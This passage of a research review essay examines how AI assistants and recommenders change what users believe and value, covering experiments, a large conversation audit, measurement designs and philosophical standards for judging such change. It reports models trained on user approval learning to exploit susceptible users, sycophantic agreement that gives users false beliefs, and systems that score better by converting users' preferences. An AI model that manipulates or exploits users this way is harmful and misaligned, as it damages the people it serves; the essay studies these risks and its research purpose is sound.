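Williams and colleagues found that training on approval also made Gemma 2 models behave harmfully, including one with 27 billion parameters. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of the original settings and trained 11 models with a different method, in which a model writes several answers to the same message and learns from which of them score best. Half of their simulated users were susceptible, so the study doesn't test whether a model would learn to target susceptible users if they made up just 2% of all users.

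Some models again learned to treat susceptible users worse. Larger models did this less in the therapy setting (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation), but more when users were considering a harmful act for the first time (0.81) and when users asked about politics (0.72).

One reason seems to be how the model learned about the user. In the therapy setting, the instructions gave the model the role of a therapist and explicitly identified some users as vulnerable, and larger models took more care with them. In the other two settings, the model had to infer from writing style that a user wanted validation or had firm political views, and larger models were better at detecting and exploiting this. When the researchers added a therapist's role and explicit user descriptions to the first-time setting and removed the differences in style, larger models no longer exploited susceptible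 users more than smaller ones did.

Safety training also mattered. Two medium-sized models without it exploited susceptible users about as much as the smallest safety-trained models did. Training on approval therefore risks teaching a model to target susceptible users, but does not always do so. In the two advice settings, a model could also earn more approval harmlessly by asking the user a question. Eshuijs and colleagues tested no model with more than 14 billion parameters, so their results may not apply to the much larger models that companies now offer.

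### Ten minutes with an assistant

An assistant could also influence what people want without being rewarded for it. Rahman, Sadek and Desai tested this in an experiment reported in *Deflecting the Value Compass* (September 2026). They asked 200 US adults to advise people who had described real dilemmas on Reddit. Each dilemma set personal interests against duties or ties to other people. One person, for example, had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner was happy.

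For each of three dilemmas, participants read a description, wrote at least 30 words of advice and filled in a questionnaire about their values. Only the second dilemma used AI. Before writing their advice on it, 150 people discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, 50 with each, for up to ten minutes or until they had sent at least five messages. The other 50 read a fixed, AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

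The instructions to all three assistants described a thinking partner, "never telling them what to recommend", and mentioned no particular values. Every conversation began with the same question, which asked for the main things to weigh.

The questionnaire contained 19 short descriptions of people, different ones each time, and participants rated how much each person was like them from 1 to 6. The researchers subtracted each participant's average rating, so that someone who gave high ratings to everything would not seem to value everything more than other people do. They then calculated a score for personal focus:

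personal focus = average for personal values − average for social values

Personal values include independence and success, and social values include security, tradition and concern for others. Before any contact with AI, all four groups leaned toward social values. After talking to an assistant, three of the groups leaned toward personal values. The table shows how much further these three moved than the group that read the fixed text, in points and in standard deviations (d).

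| Assistant | Extra shift toward personal focus | d |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Claude | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Gemini | 0.31 | 0.37 |

The largest of these effects would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 69th percentile. Nearly all of the shift came from higher ratings for success and status, while ratings for concern for others hardly fell. The effects did not differ significantly among the three assistants, and people who liked the assistant more did not shift more.

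People also reused words and ideas from their own conversation in their advice. Despite a common push in one direction, neither their advice nor the values they ranked highest became more alike.

Most of the difference disappeared by the next task, which used a new dilemma and no AI. The gaps between the conversation groups and the control group then ranged from −0.06 to 0.08 points, and none was statistically significant. About a third of the narrowing came from the control group moving toward personal values. With 50 people per group, each gap has a margin of error of roughly 0.26 points, so a small lasting effect is possible.

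In the last task, however, people who had talked to ChatGPT or Gemini varied less than the control group in how strongly they favoured some values over others. This was partly because variation in the control group had increased.

The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so the experiment gives good evidence that the conversations caused the temporary shift, but it is less clear which part of the conversations did. People who talked to an assistant spent about four minutes longer on the second task, and thinking about the dilemma for that long on their own might have had a similar effect. The assistants, unlike the fixed text, could also bring up new considerations. As in the experiment on personality traits, a comparison group that only wrote about the topic would help, and so would one that talked to a person.

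The questionnaire also measured how people described themselves, which may not match what they want. Someone who has just discussed careers for ten minutes may more easily remember times when they were ambitious. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the conversation temporarily made some values more prominent. That would be a smaller change than a new preference, but it could still affect a choice.

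### Whether a temporary shift matters

Rahman and colleagues argue that even a brief shift in values matters when it happens during a decision, because the values most active at that time best predict what a person will choose. People often consult an assistant while they are deciding. If someone asks about a job offer in another city and accepts it within the hour, the shift may last long enough to affect the decision, but if they wait a week, their usual priorities will probably have returned.

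The experiment can't show that such decisions change, because the researchers did not score whether the advice favoured personal or social interests. Participants were also advising strangers. People might be harder to influence about their own lives, where they know what they care about, or easier, because they would talk for longer and reveal more. Either way, a shift of under half a point would matter mainly when the options are nearly balanced.

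A chat with an ambitious friend probably does the same, but people have different friends, who push them in different directions, while all three assistants pushed the same way. If that holds for other dilemmas and in other countries, the effects would not cancel out across millions of users. The experiment covered only three dilemmas, which the researchers chose because they set personal and social values against each other.

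An assistant can shift what users value without any incentive to do so. The experiment gives no evidence that any company trained its assistant to make people value success more. A test for manipulation based on incentives or intent could therefore miss such shifts, and removing bad incentives from training would not prevent all of them.

A decision can also outlast the shift that influenced it. People partly infer what they value from what they have done. Someone who moved to another city for a better-paid job might later conclude that they have always been ambitious, even if they would have stayed had they decided a day later. Researchers could test this by following up with people months after they consulted an assistant about a real decision, and asking what they chose and how they explain it.

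## How the influence could be measured

The simplest way to check a system that is already in use is to compare its guesses about people with what those people later say or do. This comparison stops working once the system acts on its guesses. Suppose an assistant infers from someone's messages that they are anxious, asks them about their worries and recommends breathing exercises. A month later, they tick "anxious" on a questionnaire. They would give the same answer whether the assistant had been right all along, had made them more anxious, or had taught them to call their restlessness anxiety.

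### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general account of this problem. It calls a prediction performative if acting on it influences the outcome it is about. In the paper's main example, a bank estimates that an applicant is likely to default on a loan and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Another example is recommendations, which shape what people like and therefore what they consume.

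Machine learning normally assumes that the people a model will meet resemble those in its training data. Perdomo and colleagues let the population depend on the model. If θ stands for the model's settings, D(θ) is the population that results from using a model with those settings, and the error that matters is the error on that population:

performative risk(θ) = average error of model θ on D(θ)

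Changing θ changes both the predictions and the people they are tested on. Companies often respond to such changes by retraining the model on newer data. If small changes in the model always cause only small changes in people, and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions, repeated retraining settles on a model that fits the population it has produced. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable.

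"Performative Prediction" gives the example of a coin whose bias depends on the prediction, which can be adapted to anxiety. Suppose that 65% of a group of users would report anxiety if no model made predictions about them, and that the actual rate rises by 2.5 points for every 10 points the prediction is above 50%. A model trained on earlier data predicts 65%, which raises the rate to 68.75%. After retraining, it predicts 68.75%, and the rate rises to about 69.7%. After a few more rounds, both settle at about 70%. The prediction is then accurate and retraining no longer changes it, but the rate is 5 points higher than it would be without the model.

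An unstable model can have a lower error than a stable one. In the same example, a model that predicts 80% pushes the actual rate up to 72.5%. Its prediction is 7.5 points too high, but its average squared error is lower than the stable model's (0.205 against 0.210) because users become easier to predict as more of them report anxiety. A company that picked the model with the lowest error in use would therefore pick one that changes people more. Krueger and colleagues described the same incentive in recommenders.

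Data collected after a model goes into use may not reveal its influence. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape outcomes even when no practical test on the resulting data can tell its predictions from the truth. Retraining can also make things worse, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which it settles on the model with the highest performative risk, which is the expected loss on data shaped by the model's own use.

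### When the evidence is a person's own account

A bank can at least see whether a borrower repays, but the evidence that someone is anxious is mostly what they say about themselves. Being labelled anxious can change what they say even if their anxiety stays the same. *Mental AI*, a theoretical preprint from July 2026, calls this problem post-deployment criterion endogeneity. The criterion is the evidence used to check a classification, and here the classification has helped produce that evidence.

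The preprint uses a set of equations to keep track of what could affect what. In simplified form:

guess = f(behaviour, report, circumstances)

response = g(guess, context)

later state = h(state, response, other events)

later report = k(later state, response, other events)

The response includes what the system does and any decisions other people make because of the guess. It appears in both of the last two lines, so a person's report can change because their state changed or because the response altered how they describe it. The guess appears in neither line because it can affect people only through what the system then shows them or how others treat them. An evaluator would like to compare the guess with the person's later state, but has only reports, behaviour and records, and the response may have altered all of them.

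*Mental AI* contrasts external criteria, such as loan repayment or body temperature, with reflexive ones, such as self-reported anxiety, which people partly produce by interpreting themselves. People can start reporting anxiety just by coming to think of themselves as anxious, but a borrower's self-image alone doesn't cause a default. A high interest rate can, so external criteria can be influenced too. The preprint has no new data and leaves open how often such self-interpretation distorts real evaluations.

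### Telling half of the users

Random assignment can separate a classifier's accuracy from the effect of telling people how they were classified. Suppose an assistant classifies 1,000 users as anxious. The company tells a random 500 of them about the classification and otherwise treats everyone the same. Three months later, 350 of those who were told and 250 of those who weren't report anxiety.

apparent accuracy among the told = 350 / 500 = 70%

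rate without telling = 250 / 500 = 50%

produced by telling = 70% − 50% = 20 percentage points

If the company had told everyone, it would have seen only the 70% figure and might have credited all of it to the classifier. With 500 people in each group, the 20-point difference has a margin of error of about 6 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

Accuracy here means the share of people classed as anxious who later report anxiety. Even the 50% doesn't necessarily show skill, because if half of all users report anxiety, picking people at random would do as well. The 20 points are also a net figure. Telling people how they were classed might have led 25% of the group to report anxiety they otherwise wouldn't have, and reassured another 5% who would have reported it.

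The experiment shows that telling people changed their reports, but not whether it changed their condition. To find out, the company could have clinicians interview everyone without knowing whom it had told or what the classifier had guessed. It could also collect records of behaviour. The table shows two possible results, with invented numbers.

| | Untold | Told, if only the description changed | Told, if the condition changed |
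|---|---|---|---|
| Reports anxiety | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Clinician finds an anxiety disorder | 30% | 30% | 45% |
| Sleep tracker shows poor sleep | 35% | 35% | 50% |

Keeping the clinicians uninformed stops their expectations from biasing the assessment, but the users' expectations still can. Someone who has learned that they are anxious may describe ordinary worry to a clinician as a symptom, just as people who heard that they had a genetic predisposition to depression remembered more symptoms. Sleep trackers and attendance records are less vulnerable to this bias, though a belief can also change the behaviour they record. The best evidence that the condition itself has changed would be a change in several measures at once, including some that people can't easily control.

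A diabetes trial, *Lifestyle Advice Combined with Personalized Estimates of Genetic or Phenotypic Risk*, measured physical activity objectively. The researchers gave 569 healthy adults in England lifestyle advice, and a random two thirds also received an estimate of their risk of type 2 diabetes. Eight weeks later, the groups' activity levels did not differ significantly. If the researchers had only asked people about their exercise, those who had been told their risk might have given more flattering answers.

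*Mental AI* also suggests that the company tell one random group that they seem anxious and another that they seem stressed. If each group's self-reports moved toward its own label but clinicians found no difference between the groups, the labels would have changed only how people described themselves.

Researchers could have a recommender use its classification of each user to choose content for half of the users and ignore the classification for the rest, then ask both groups about themselves. They would vary the content because recommenders don't show users a label that could be withheld. The TikTok audits varied feeds in a similar way, but without real users.

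### A trial that withheld screening results

Researchers in Germany have run a similar trial with an online depression questionnaire. *Automated Feedback After Internet-Based Depression Screening* (Kreis, König and colleagues, 2025) reports that 5,457 people began the questionnaire, and that 1,178 of them scored high enough to suggest depression and had not been diagnosed with or treated for it in the past year. The researchers randomly assigned these 1,178 people to see no result, a standard result or a result tailored to their symptoms. Both kinds of result said that the person had significant depressive symptoms, advised them to see a professional and described treatments. *Do illness beliefs predict uptake of depression treatment after web-based depression screening?* reports that showing people a result did not make them less depressed or get enough of them into care.

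In *Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening*, Sikorski, Löwe and colleagues (2025) used data from 948 of the participants to check whether seeing the results did harm. People who saw a result were no more likely to be misdiagnosed, to be wrongly treated or to become much more depressed than people who saw none. After one month, however, thoughts of death or self-harm had become more frequent for 12.3% of those who saw the standard result, compared with 8.1% of those who saw the tailored result and 6.4% of those who saw no result. Only the difference between the standard result and no result was statistically significant, and by six months there was no significant difference.

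The researchers made 16 such comparisons. If the results had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one difference this strong would be about one in seven. The finding could therefore be a fluke, but the possible harm is serious enough to justify another trial.

The trial is good evidence against a large nocebo effect in people who already have symptoms. It hardly tests self-conception, because the harms Sikorski and colleagues compared did not include mistakenly believing that one is depressed.

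Seeing a screening result may also have changed how participants described their symptoms in the study itself. Interviewers who did not know which group participants were in assessed them for depression two to five days after the screening, when many had already seen their result. If the result led some people to describe enough additional symptoms to meet the criteria for depression, a later diagnosis would not have counted as a misdiagnosis. Interviewing people before they saw a result would have avoided this.

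### Compared with what

The size of an influence depends on the baseline, which is silence in the worked example. Suppose the company also had human counsellors tell a third group that they seemed anxious, and 65% later reported anxiety. Suppose another company's assistant told a fourth group the same thing, and 75% later reported anxiety. The first assistant's influence would be 20 points compared with silence, 5 points compared with the counsellors and −5 points compared with the other assistant.

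All three figures are correct, but they use different comparisons. A company deciding whether its assistant should state a label needs the comparison with silence, while a health service that might replace counsellors with an assistant needs the comparison with counsellors. The comparison with having no system at all is the hardest to make, because people without an assistant would search the internet or watch videos instead.

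*Tailored to you* (2026) reports an experiment in which people used either a personalised or an ordinary chatbot. By the fifth session, the groups did not differ significantly in self-efficacy, or confidence in one's ability to manage things (d = −0.09 for a chatbot with memory and 0.00 for one personalised through a survey). Personalisation seems to have made little difference, but the comparison could not have detected a rise or fall in self-efficacy that was the same for every chatbot.

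*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) randomly assigned people to talk to ChatGPT about personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. Emotional support made up 43.1% of conversations in the personal group and almost none in the non-personal one, so these two groups had very different experiences. The study is a good model for research on self-conception, because most experiments so far have measured only a few minutes of conversation. But all three groups used ChatGPT, so comparing them can't show what would have happened without it.

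### Changed answers and changed standards

People can also start to use a questionnaire differently, which medical researchers call response shift. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* distinguishes changes in a person's standards, priorities and understanding of a concept. A user who has learned about anxiety might start to call a moderate worry severe, give worry more weight than sleep when judging how they are doing, or count a racing heart as anxiety. *Testing for response shift in treatment evaluation of change in self‐reported psychopathology* lists teaching patients about mental disorders among the possible causes, and an assistant does much the same when it explains a label.

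*Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* gives the example of a patient who rates his pain as 8 out of 10 before radiotherapy and 5 afterwards, an apparent improvement of 3 points. Looking back, he decides that the 8 should have been a 6, so by his new standard he has improved by only 1 point.

Researchers can ask people to rate their earlier state again after the final questionnaire, a method called the then-test. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* traces it to a 1979 study of a programme intended to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, although in interviews they said the programme had helped. The researchers suspected that participants had started to judge themselves by a stricter standard.

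The then-test relies on memory, so it works badly for labels that change what people remember. A better check would be to have everyone rate the same written description of a stranger before and after they receive a label. If users who hear that they are anxious also begin to rate the stranger as more anxious, their standard has probably changed. Interviews can help too, but they are open to interpretation. All 14 qualitative studies reviewed in *Response shifting* inferred a response shift, and 10 noted that their findings might have another explanation.

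### Following people for longer

An effect measured straight after a conversation may not last, and the shift in values that Rahman and colleagues found mostly didn't. In the worked example, the company could follow users for a year and tell the second group after three months. If reports of anxiety in that group then rose by about 20 points as well, the evidence that telling people causes the rise would be much stronger. But after three months the company would have no untold group for comparison.

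Longer studies also lose more participants. Kreis and colleagues had to leave 14% of the people in the German trial out of their analysis, mostly because those people withdrew or the researchers lost touch with them. Suppose 14% of each group in the worked example stopped answering, and among those who remained, 50% of the untold group and 70% of the told group still reported anxiety. If every missing person in the untold group was anxious and none in the told group was, the true difference would be 3 percentage points. In the opposite case, it would be 31 points. Neither extreme is likely, but people who find a label upsetting may well be more likely to leave.

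### Effects that spread

Users who are told that they are anxious may talk about it with friends in the comparison group, who are told nothing about themselves. If those friends also start to report anxiety, the difference between the groups shrinks even though the total influence has grown. Researchers can reduce this problem by assigning whole universities or towns, rather than individuals, to each group.

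Comparing whole universities rather than individual students requires more participants, because students at the same university tend to resemble one another. The number needed is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of participants at each university and ρ measures how alike they are. With 50 students at each university and a ρ of 0.02, the factor is 1.98, so the study would need about twice as many people. The study would still miss changes that reached every university at once, for instance through a popular video.

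### A study of 1.5 million conversations

A company can search the conversations it already has, which is faster than running a trial. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,499,397 conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic.

The study defines a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments do not reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. A transcript rarely reveals any of this directly, so the study mainly measured disempowerment potential, the features of a conversation that could lead to disempowerment. Reality distortion potential is present when the assistant could give the user false beliefs. Value judgment distortion potential is present when the user leaves moral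 judgments to the assistant, and action distortion potential is present when the user leaves personal decisions or actions to it, such as what to write to an ex-partner.

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations in which disempowerment was very unlikely, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on each kind of disempowerment potential. Under its instructions, repeatedly telling a distracted and forgetful user that they "could very well have ADHD" counts as moderate, while agreeing that a user's habits are common autistic traits, without mentioning that many other people have them, counts as mild. Severe cases include confirming delusions and making up information. The boundary between moderate and severe is not sharp, though, since Anthropic's summary of the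 study gives confirming a self-diagnosed rare disease without caveats as an example of a severe case.

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5% of those about health and wellness, and under 1% of those about software. It was more common when users seemed vulnerable, were attached to the assistant, depended on it or treated it as an authority.

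Claude mostly created reality distortion potential by agreeing with what users already believed, and less often by making diagnostic claims. The most common subject was what other people were thinking or feeling, though users' own identities and abilities also came up often, so only part of the 1 in 1,300 figure concerns how users understand themselves.

The rates are rough, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating them as precise. A rate of 1 in 1,300 amounts to about 1,140 conversations. If Claude Opus 4.5 had wrongly rated just 1% of the 110,233 conversations as severe, those errors alone would produce about 1,100 severe ratings. To check the ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales. The model chose the same level 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time, but one level can be the difference between moderate and severe, and 50 conversations are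 too few to rule out a 1% error rate. There was also an error in the other direction. In a separate test, the first model removed about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential, which would make the true rates higher.

To measure users' opinions, the researchers looked at more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was still above average when users also appeared to have adopted a false belief, but below average when they appeared to have acted against their values or judged by values that weren't theirs.

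That last result partly follows from how the researchers identified these cases. Expressing regret was one of the signs they used, and someone who regrets sending a message is unlikely to give the conversation a thumbs up. The result for value judgments is especially weak, because the researchers found no clear example to test that classifier on. The higher ratings for potential are more informative, because they suggest that a company that trained its assistant on thumbs up could make these conversations more common. Sharma and colleagues also tested one of Anthropic's reward models on 360 invented prompts and found that it neither encouraged nor discouraged disempowering answers much.

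The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The assistant, its users, or the conversations they choose to rate may have changed, and the study can't separate these explanations.

The study also cannot measure lasting change, because it treats each conversation separately, with no record of what the user believed before or afterward. A man who has thought for years that he is a prophet and one whom the assistant convinced that evening could leave similar transcripts. The researchers found signs that users had adopted or acted on a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of actions that conflicted with users' values in 0.018%. They regard these as minimums, since people who later regret something may never return to say so. But a user who writes "you've opened my eyes" may also later change their mind. The study is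 most useful for identifying which kinds of conversation to follow up with interviews and trials, which both Anthropic and the researchers recommend.

### A design that could detect a full loop

In a full loop, the classification itself eventually changes. Official diagnostic criteria change too slowly to be a good place to look for such loops, but a company can retrain its classifier every few months, so a loop involving the classifier could be much faster.

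Researchers could run a two-year trial at 60 universities. At 30 of them, chosen at random, the assistant would mention ADHD when a student's description fits it. At the other 30, it would discuss the same difficulties and recommend the same assessment without naming a condition. Fifty volunteers at each university would take part, 3,000 in all. Before the trial and at three later points, they would say whether they think they have ADHD, fill in a symptom questionnaire and rate the description of a stranger. At the three later points, clinicians would also interview the students without knowing which version they had used. The researchers would collect course records as well. Differences between the two groups would show how naming the condition changed students, which is the first half of the loop.

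For the second half, the company would retrain a separate copy of its ADHD classifier on the participants' messages from each university, then run all 60 copies on the same set of conversations from before the trial. It would need all 60 because any two copies would differ a little by chance. If the copies from universities where the assistant named ADHD applied the label to different people than the other copies did, the category would have changed in whom it covers.

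The researchers would have to remove the assistant's messages from the training data. Otherwise, the classifier could learn the assistant's wording even if the students hadn't changed. They would also check whether the new classifications match how students had changed. For example, if students who adopted the label began describing lost keys as a symptom, the retrained copies should give lost keys more weight. To test for a loop in the popular idea of ADHD, the researchers could ask other students at each university to describe a typical person with ADHD.

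Such a trial would be expensive. Interviewing 3,000 students three times, at two hours per interview including the write-up, would keep ten clinicians busy for a year. If as small a share of people qualified as in the German trial, about 14,000 would have to begin screening. To test the second half of the loop, the trial would compare 60 universities, however many students took part, so it could reliably detect only a large difference of about 0.7 standard deviations.

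Ethics would further limit such a study. Researchers can't give students a false label and leave it uncorrected for two years, and the Toronto researchers corrected theirs after a week. The study could compare only replies that clinicians would consider acceptable, and these probably differ less in their effects. Researchers would also have to help anyone in danger. The German trial gave urgent advice to everyone who reported frequent suicidal thoughts, including people who weren't shown a result, even though this made the groups more alike.

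Consent is a problem too, because students who know that a study is about ADHD may start to wonder whether they have it. The German researchers advertised their study as being about stress and well-being, but told people that some would get feedback on their answers. A trial of whole universities would also affect students who never agreed to take part, since they would hear about ADHD from friends who did. The universities would have to approve the trial on their behalf, and the researchers would need a rule for stopping early if one version of the assistant seemed harmful.

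## Which self should judge the change

A trial could show how much an assistant changed its users, but not whether the change was good for them. Researchers could ask the users, but the answer may depend on when they ask.

Suppose the student from the earlier example plans in September to become a historian and is proud of reading difficult books. By June, after months of watching ADHD videos and talking with an assistant, they believe they have ADHD, read only short texts and want a job with plenty of variety. They are content, though this change would have dismayed them in September. Philosophers describe this as a conflict between an earlier and a later self, meaning one person's values and beliefs at two different times.

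In the second case, which is real, the BBC journalist Ellie House noticed that Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian or bisexual characters and that Spotify had suggested a "sapphic" playlist, and she came to realise she was bisexual. Brown presents this as a recommender helping someone understand herself. A good standard should explain what went wrong for the student without implying that something also went wrong for House.

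### Earlier and later preferences

One standard is what the person wanted before the system influenced them. This standard explains why the student's year looks bad, but it also rules out changes that people are glad of. As Brown points out, House is unlikely to have asked for sapphic music, so a feed that followed only her requests might never have prompted the question.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled what happens when assistants hold people to their past values, a danger they call value lock-in. Leaving out friends and chance, a person's values V change at each step as follows:

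change in V = w × (E − V) + α × (M − V)

Here V is the person's values, E is the values that suit present circumstances, M is the assistant's picture of the person's values, and w and α are how strongly experience and the assistant pull on V. Suppose V and M start at 0, circumstances change so that E is 1, and the assistant never updates M. V then settles at w / (w + α). If the assistant pulls four times as strongly as experience, V moves only a fifth of the way to E. If the assistant keeps updating M, V eventually reaches E, but more slowly than it would without the assistant. The model uses no data from real users, and it assumes that circumstances determine which values are best, which is much of what is in dispute.

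Judging a change by people's later preferences allows for learning, since they know more about the change after living with it. But any influence thorough enough to win someone over would then count as an improvement. The philosopher Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) discusses adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting their wants to what they think they can get, like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The student may have stopped wanting to read long books because they came to believe they couldn't. If so, their contentment in June is weak evidence that they are better off.

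Adapting can also be sensible. A violinist who injures a hand and comes to love teaching has adjusted to a real limit, whereas the student's limit is imaginary. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that besides getting what they seem to want, people also need meaningful options, an understanding of the consequences, and the ability to refuse, leave or revise their goals.

### Why simple rules fail

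*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) puts the problem in mathematical form. Reinforcement learning normally uses one fixed reward function, which scores each action the software might take. In the paper's model, the reward function represents how a person would rate each action, and it can change, partly because of what the software does. The same person may rate an action differently at different times, so a designer has to choose which ratings count.

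In one example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob rates being shown them at −100 and the system doing nothing at 10. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates being shown more at 100 and the system doing nothing at −100. The table gives the totals over three steps.

| Whose ratings count | Show them every time | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
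| Bob's at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 |
| Bob's at the end | 300 | 30 |
| Bob's at the start | −300 | 30 |

Under either of the first two rules, the system does best by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues think that recommenders trained for long-term engagement roughly follow the first rule, and that assistants trained on people's judgments of finished answers roughly follow the second.

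Using Bob's starting preferences protects him only if he starts using the system before he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If he already is one, the same rule favours keeping him one, even if he later has doubts. The rule can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

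Carroll and colleagues considered five other rules, each with its own weakness.

| Rule | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Use the preferences the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on those preferences, and can still push the poet into poetry |
| Forbid any effect on how preferences develop | May leave the system able to do almost nothing |
| Consider only the next step | Can still reward influence that pays at once, such as clickbait |
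| Treat one set of preferences as correct | Someone has to decide which |
| Act only if every version of the person would rate the result at least as highly as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

If a rule counts preferences that the system can change, the system may score better by changing them. Rules that fix the preferences in advance, or give every possible self a veto, tend to block welcome changes as well. For example, if a student does have undiagnosed ADHD but is ashamed of the idea, the ashamed self's veto could be enough to stop an assistant from ever mentioning it.

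Carroll and colleagues also argue that no formula of this kind always gives the right answer. They imagine Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch while an AI trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge now but will want nudges once she is energised. Her ratings are the same as Bob's, so someone who thinks the trainer should nudge Diana but nobody should convert Bob can't get both answers from a formula that uses only those ratings.

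The argument works because the model omits so much, including whether what Bob learns is true. The researchers accept that a fuller description might distinguish the cases, but doubt that developers could collect all the relevant information. Their examples are invented, so they show that each rule can fail but not how often it would.

The model's omission matters for the student because much of what changed is a belief, and in this example the belief is false. In both September and June, the student presumably wants to know whether they have ADHD, so an assessment can correct that part of the change without anyone choosing between the September self and the June self. A conflict of values remains only if the student still wants the other career afterwards.

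### What people would want on reflection

Another standard is what someone would want if they knew the relevant facts and thought calmly about them. This standard works for the student, who would drop the false belief and then reconsider the career. But nobody can observe these preferences, and people can easily mistake their own opinions for what someone else would want on reflection.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, try to make the idea usable. They think giving every version of a person a veto is too cautious, and instead propose limits on how a system may change people. One limit, "reflective endorsement", caps how dissatisfied a person may be when they look back. But Kanwal and Tran measure dissatisfaction by the person's final preferences, so Bob's conversion would pass. Another limit caps the conflict between a person's wants, goals, identity and values, but a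 single-minded conspiracy theorist may have less of this conflict than most people. Protecting Bob therefore depends on their further requirements, that people's values stay grounded in evidence and that systems do not manipulate people.

People may also be unable to reflect on a change beforehand. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences teach people things they could not have learned otherwise and change what they care about. Someone without children can't fully know what being a parent would be like for them, and becoming one may give them new values. Paul suggests that people can instead choose based on whether they want to discover who they would become. The student never made such a choice. Paul's argument supports letting people risk changing themselves, but it doesn't justify a company taking that risk for them.

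Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) proposes a compromise in which people decide by a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves value. Suppose the student would rate the historian's life at 6 out of 10 in both September and June, but the new life at 3 in September and 8 in June. With equal weights, the new life averages 5.5, which is lower than the historian's life. If the later self gets 70% of the weight, the new life averages 6.5, which is higher.

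Someone making their own decision can think about which weights seem right, but a company that used this average would have a reason to make the later self more enthusiastic. If the June rating rose from 8 to 10, the new life would score 6.5 even with equal weights.

### Whether the process was acceptable

People can come to approve of a change because they thought it through or because they lost the ability to object. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) makes this point about AI systems, where an informed change of goals and the direct erasure of an objection can produce the same later approval. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) separates "legitimate" changes in moral preferences, which an AI system should take into account, from "illegitimate" ones, which it might ignore. These distinctions suggest judging how a change came about and asking whether the person could accept that process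 if they understood it.

If the student knew how the feed had chosen its clips, and that the assistant had only the student's own account to go on, they would probably not accept this as a way to find out about their health, either in September or in June. They might well accept a conversation in which the assistant also mentioned poor sleep and exam stress, and explained what an assessment would check. House's case looks better because the recommendations led her to a question she could answer from her own feelings, whereas nobody can confirm ADHD that way.

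People's opinions of a process can change too, and a converted Bob might be grateful for every video. Requiring both the earlier and the later self to accept the process would resolve Bob's case, but it would rule out some good interventions, such as persuading a reluctant drinker to get treatment. A bad process can also have a good result. If a misleading video prompts someone with undiagnosed ADHD to see a doctor, who diagnoses it correctly, the video's flaws give them no reason to reject the diagnosis. Whether a person should keep a new self-conception therefore depends more on whether it is accurate than on how they came to it. The process is a better standard for judging what a system should do.

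### Authenticity

Brown's standard is authenticity, whose two main parts are acting on desires one endorses and understanding oneself. The first part comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting to keep scrolling, from second-order desires about which desires to have. Brown describes a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and would rather be a painter. She wants to go to work enough to do it every day, but she doesn't endorse that desire.

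Brown argues that recommenders hinder the first part of authenticity because they learn mostly from behaviour, which doesn't show whether people endorse the desires behind it. Brown also cites an experiment by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, in which 78% of participants set binding limits on their own screen time and kept using them into the final weeks, without any reward. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day. This is good evidence that many people use their phones more than they would like, though it doesn't show how much of the excess is due to recommendations.

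Recommenders can help with self-understanding, as they did for House. The philosopher Casey Doyle objects that people who rely on algorithms to learn about their own minds give up the job of making up their minds. Brown replies that House used the feed to raise a question rather than simply deferring to it. That reply is fair for House, but a student who treats a feed full of ADHD videos as a diagnosis is deferring to it.

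Authenticity doesn't settle the conflict between selves, because second-order desires change too. Brown accepts that people partly construct these desires, and suggests that the lawyer's wish to paint may have formed only after a colleague asked about her career. A feed could also help form such a desire, and by June the student may fully endorse wanting a different life. The second part of Brown's account is more useful, because the student's endorsement depends on a mistake about themselves.

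### Feeds that users can control and understand

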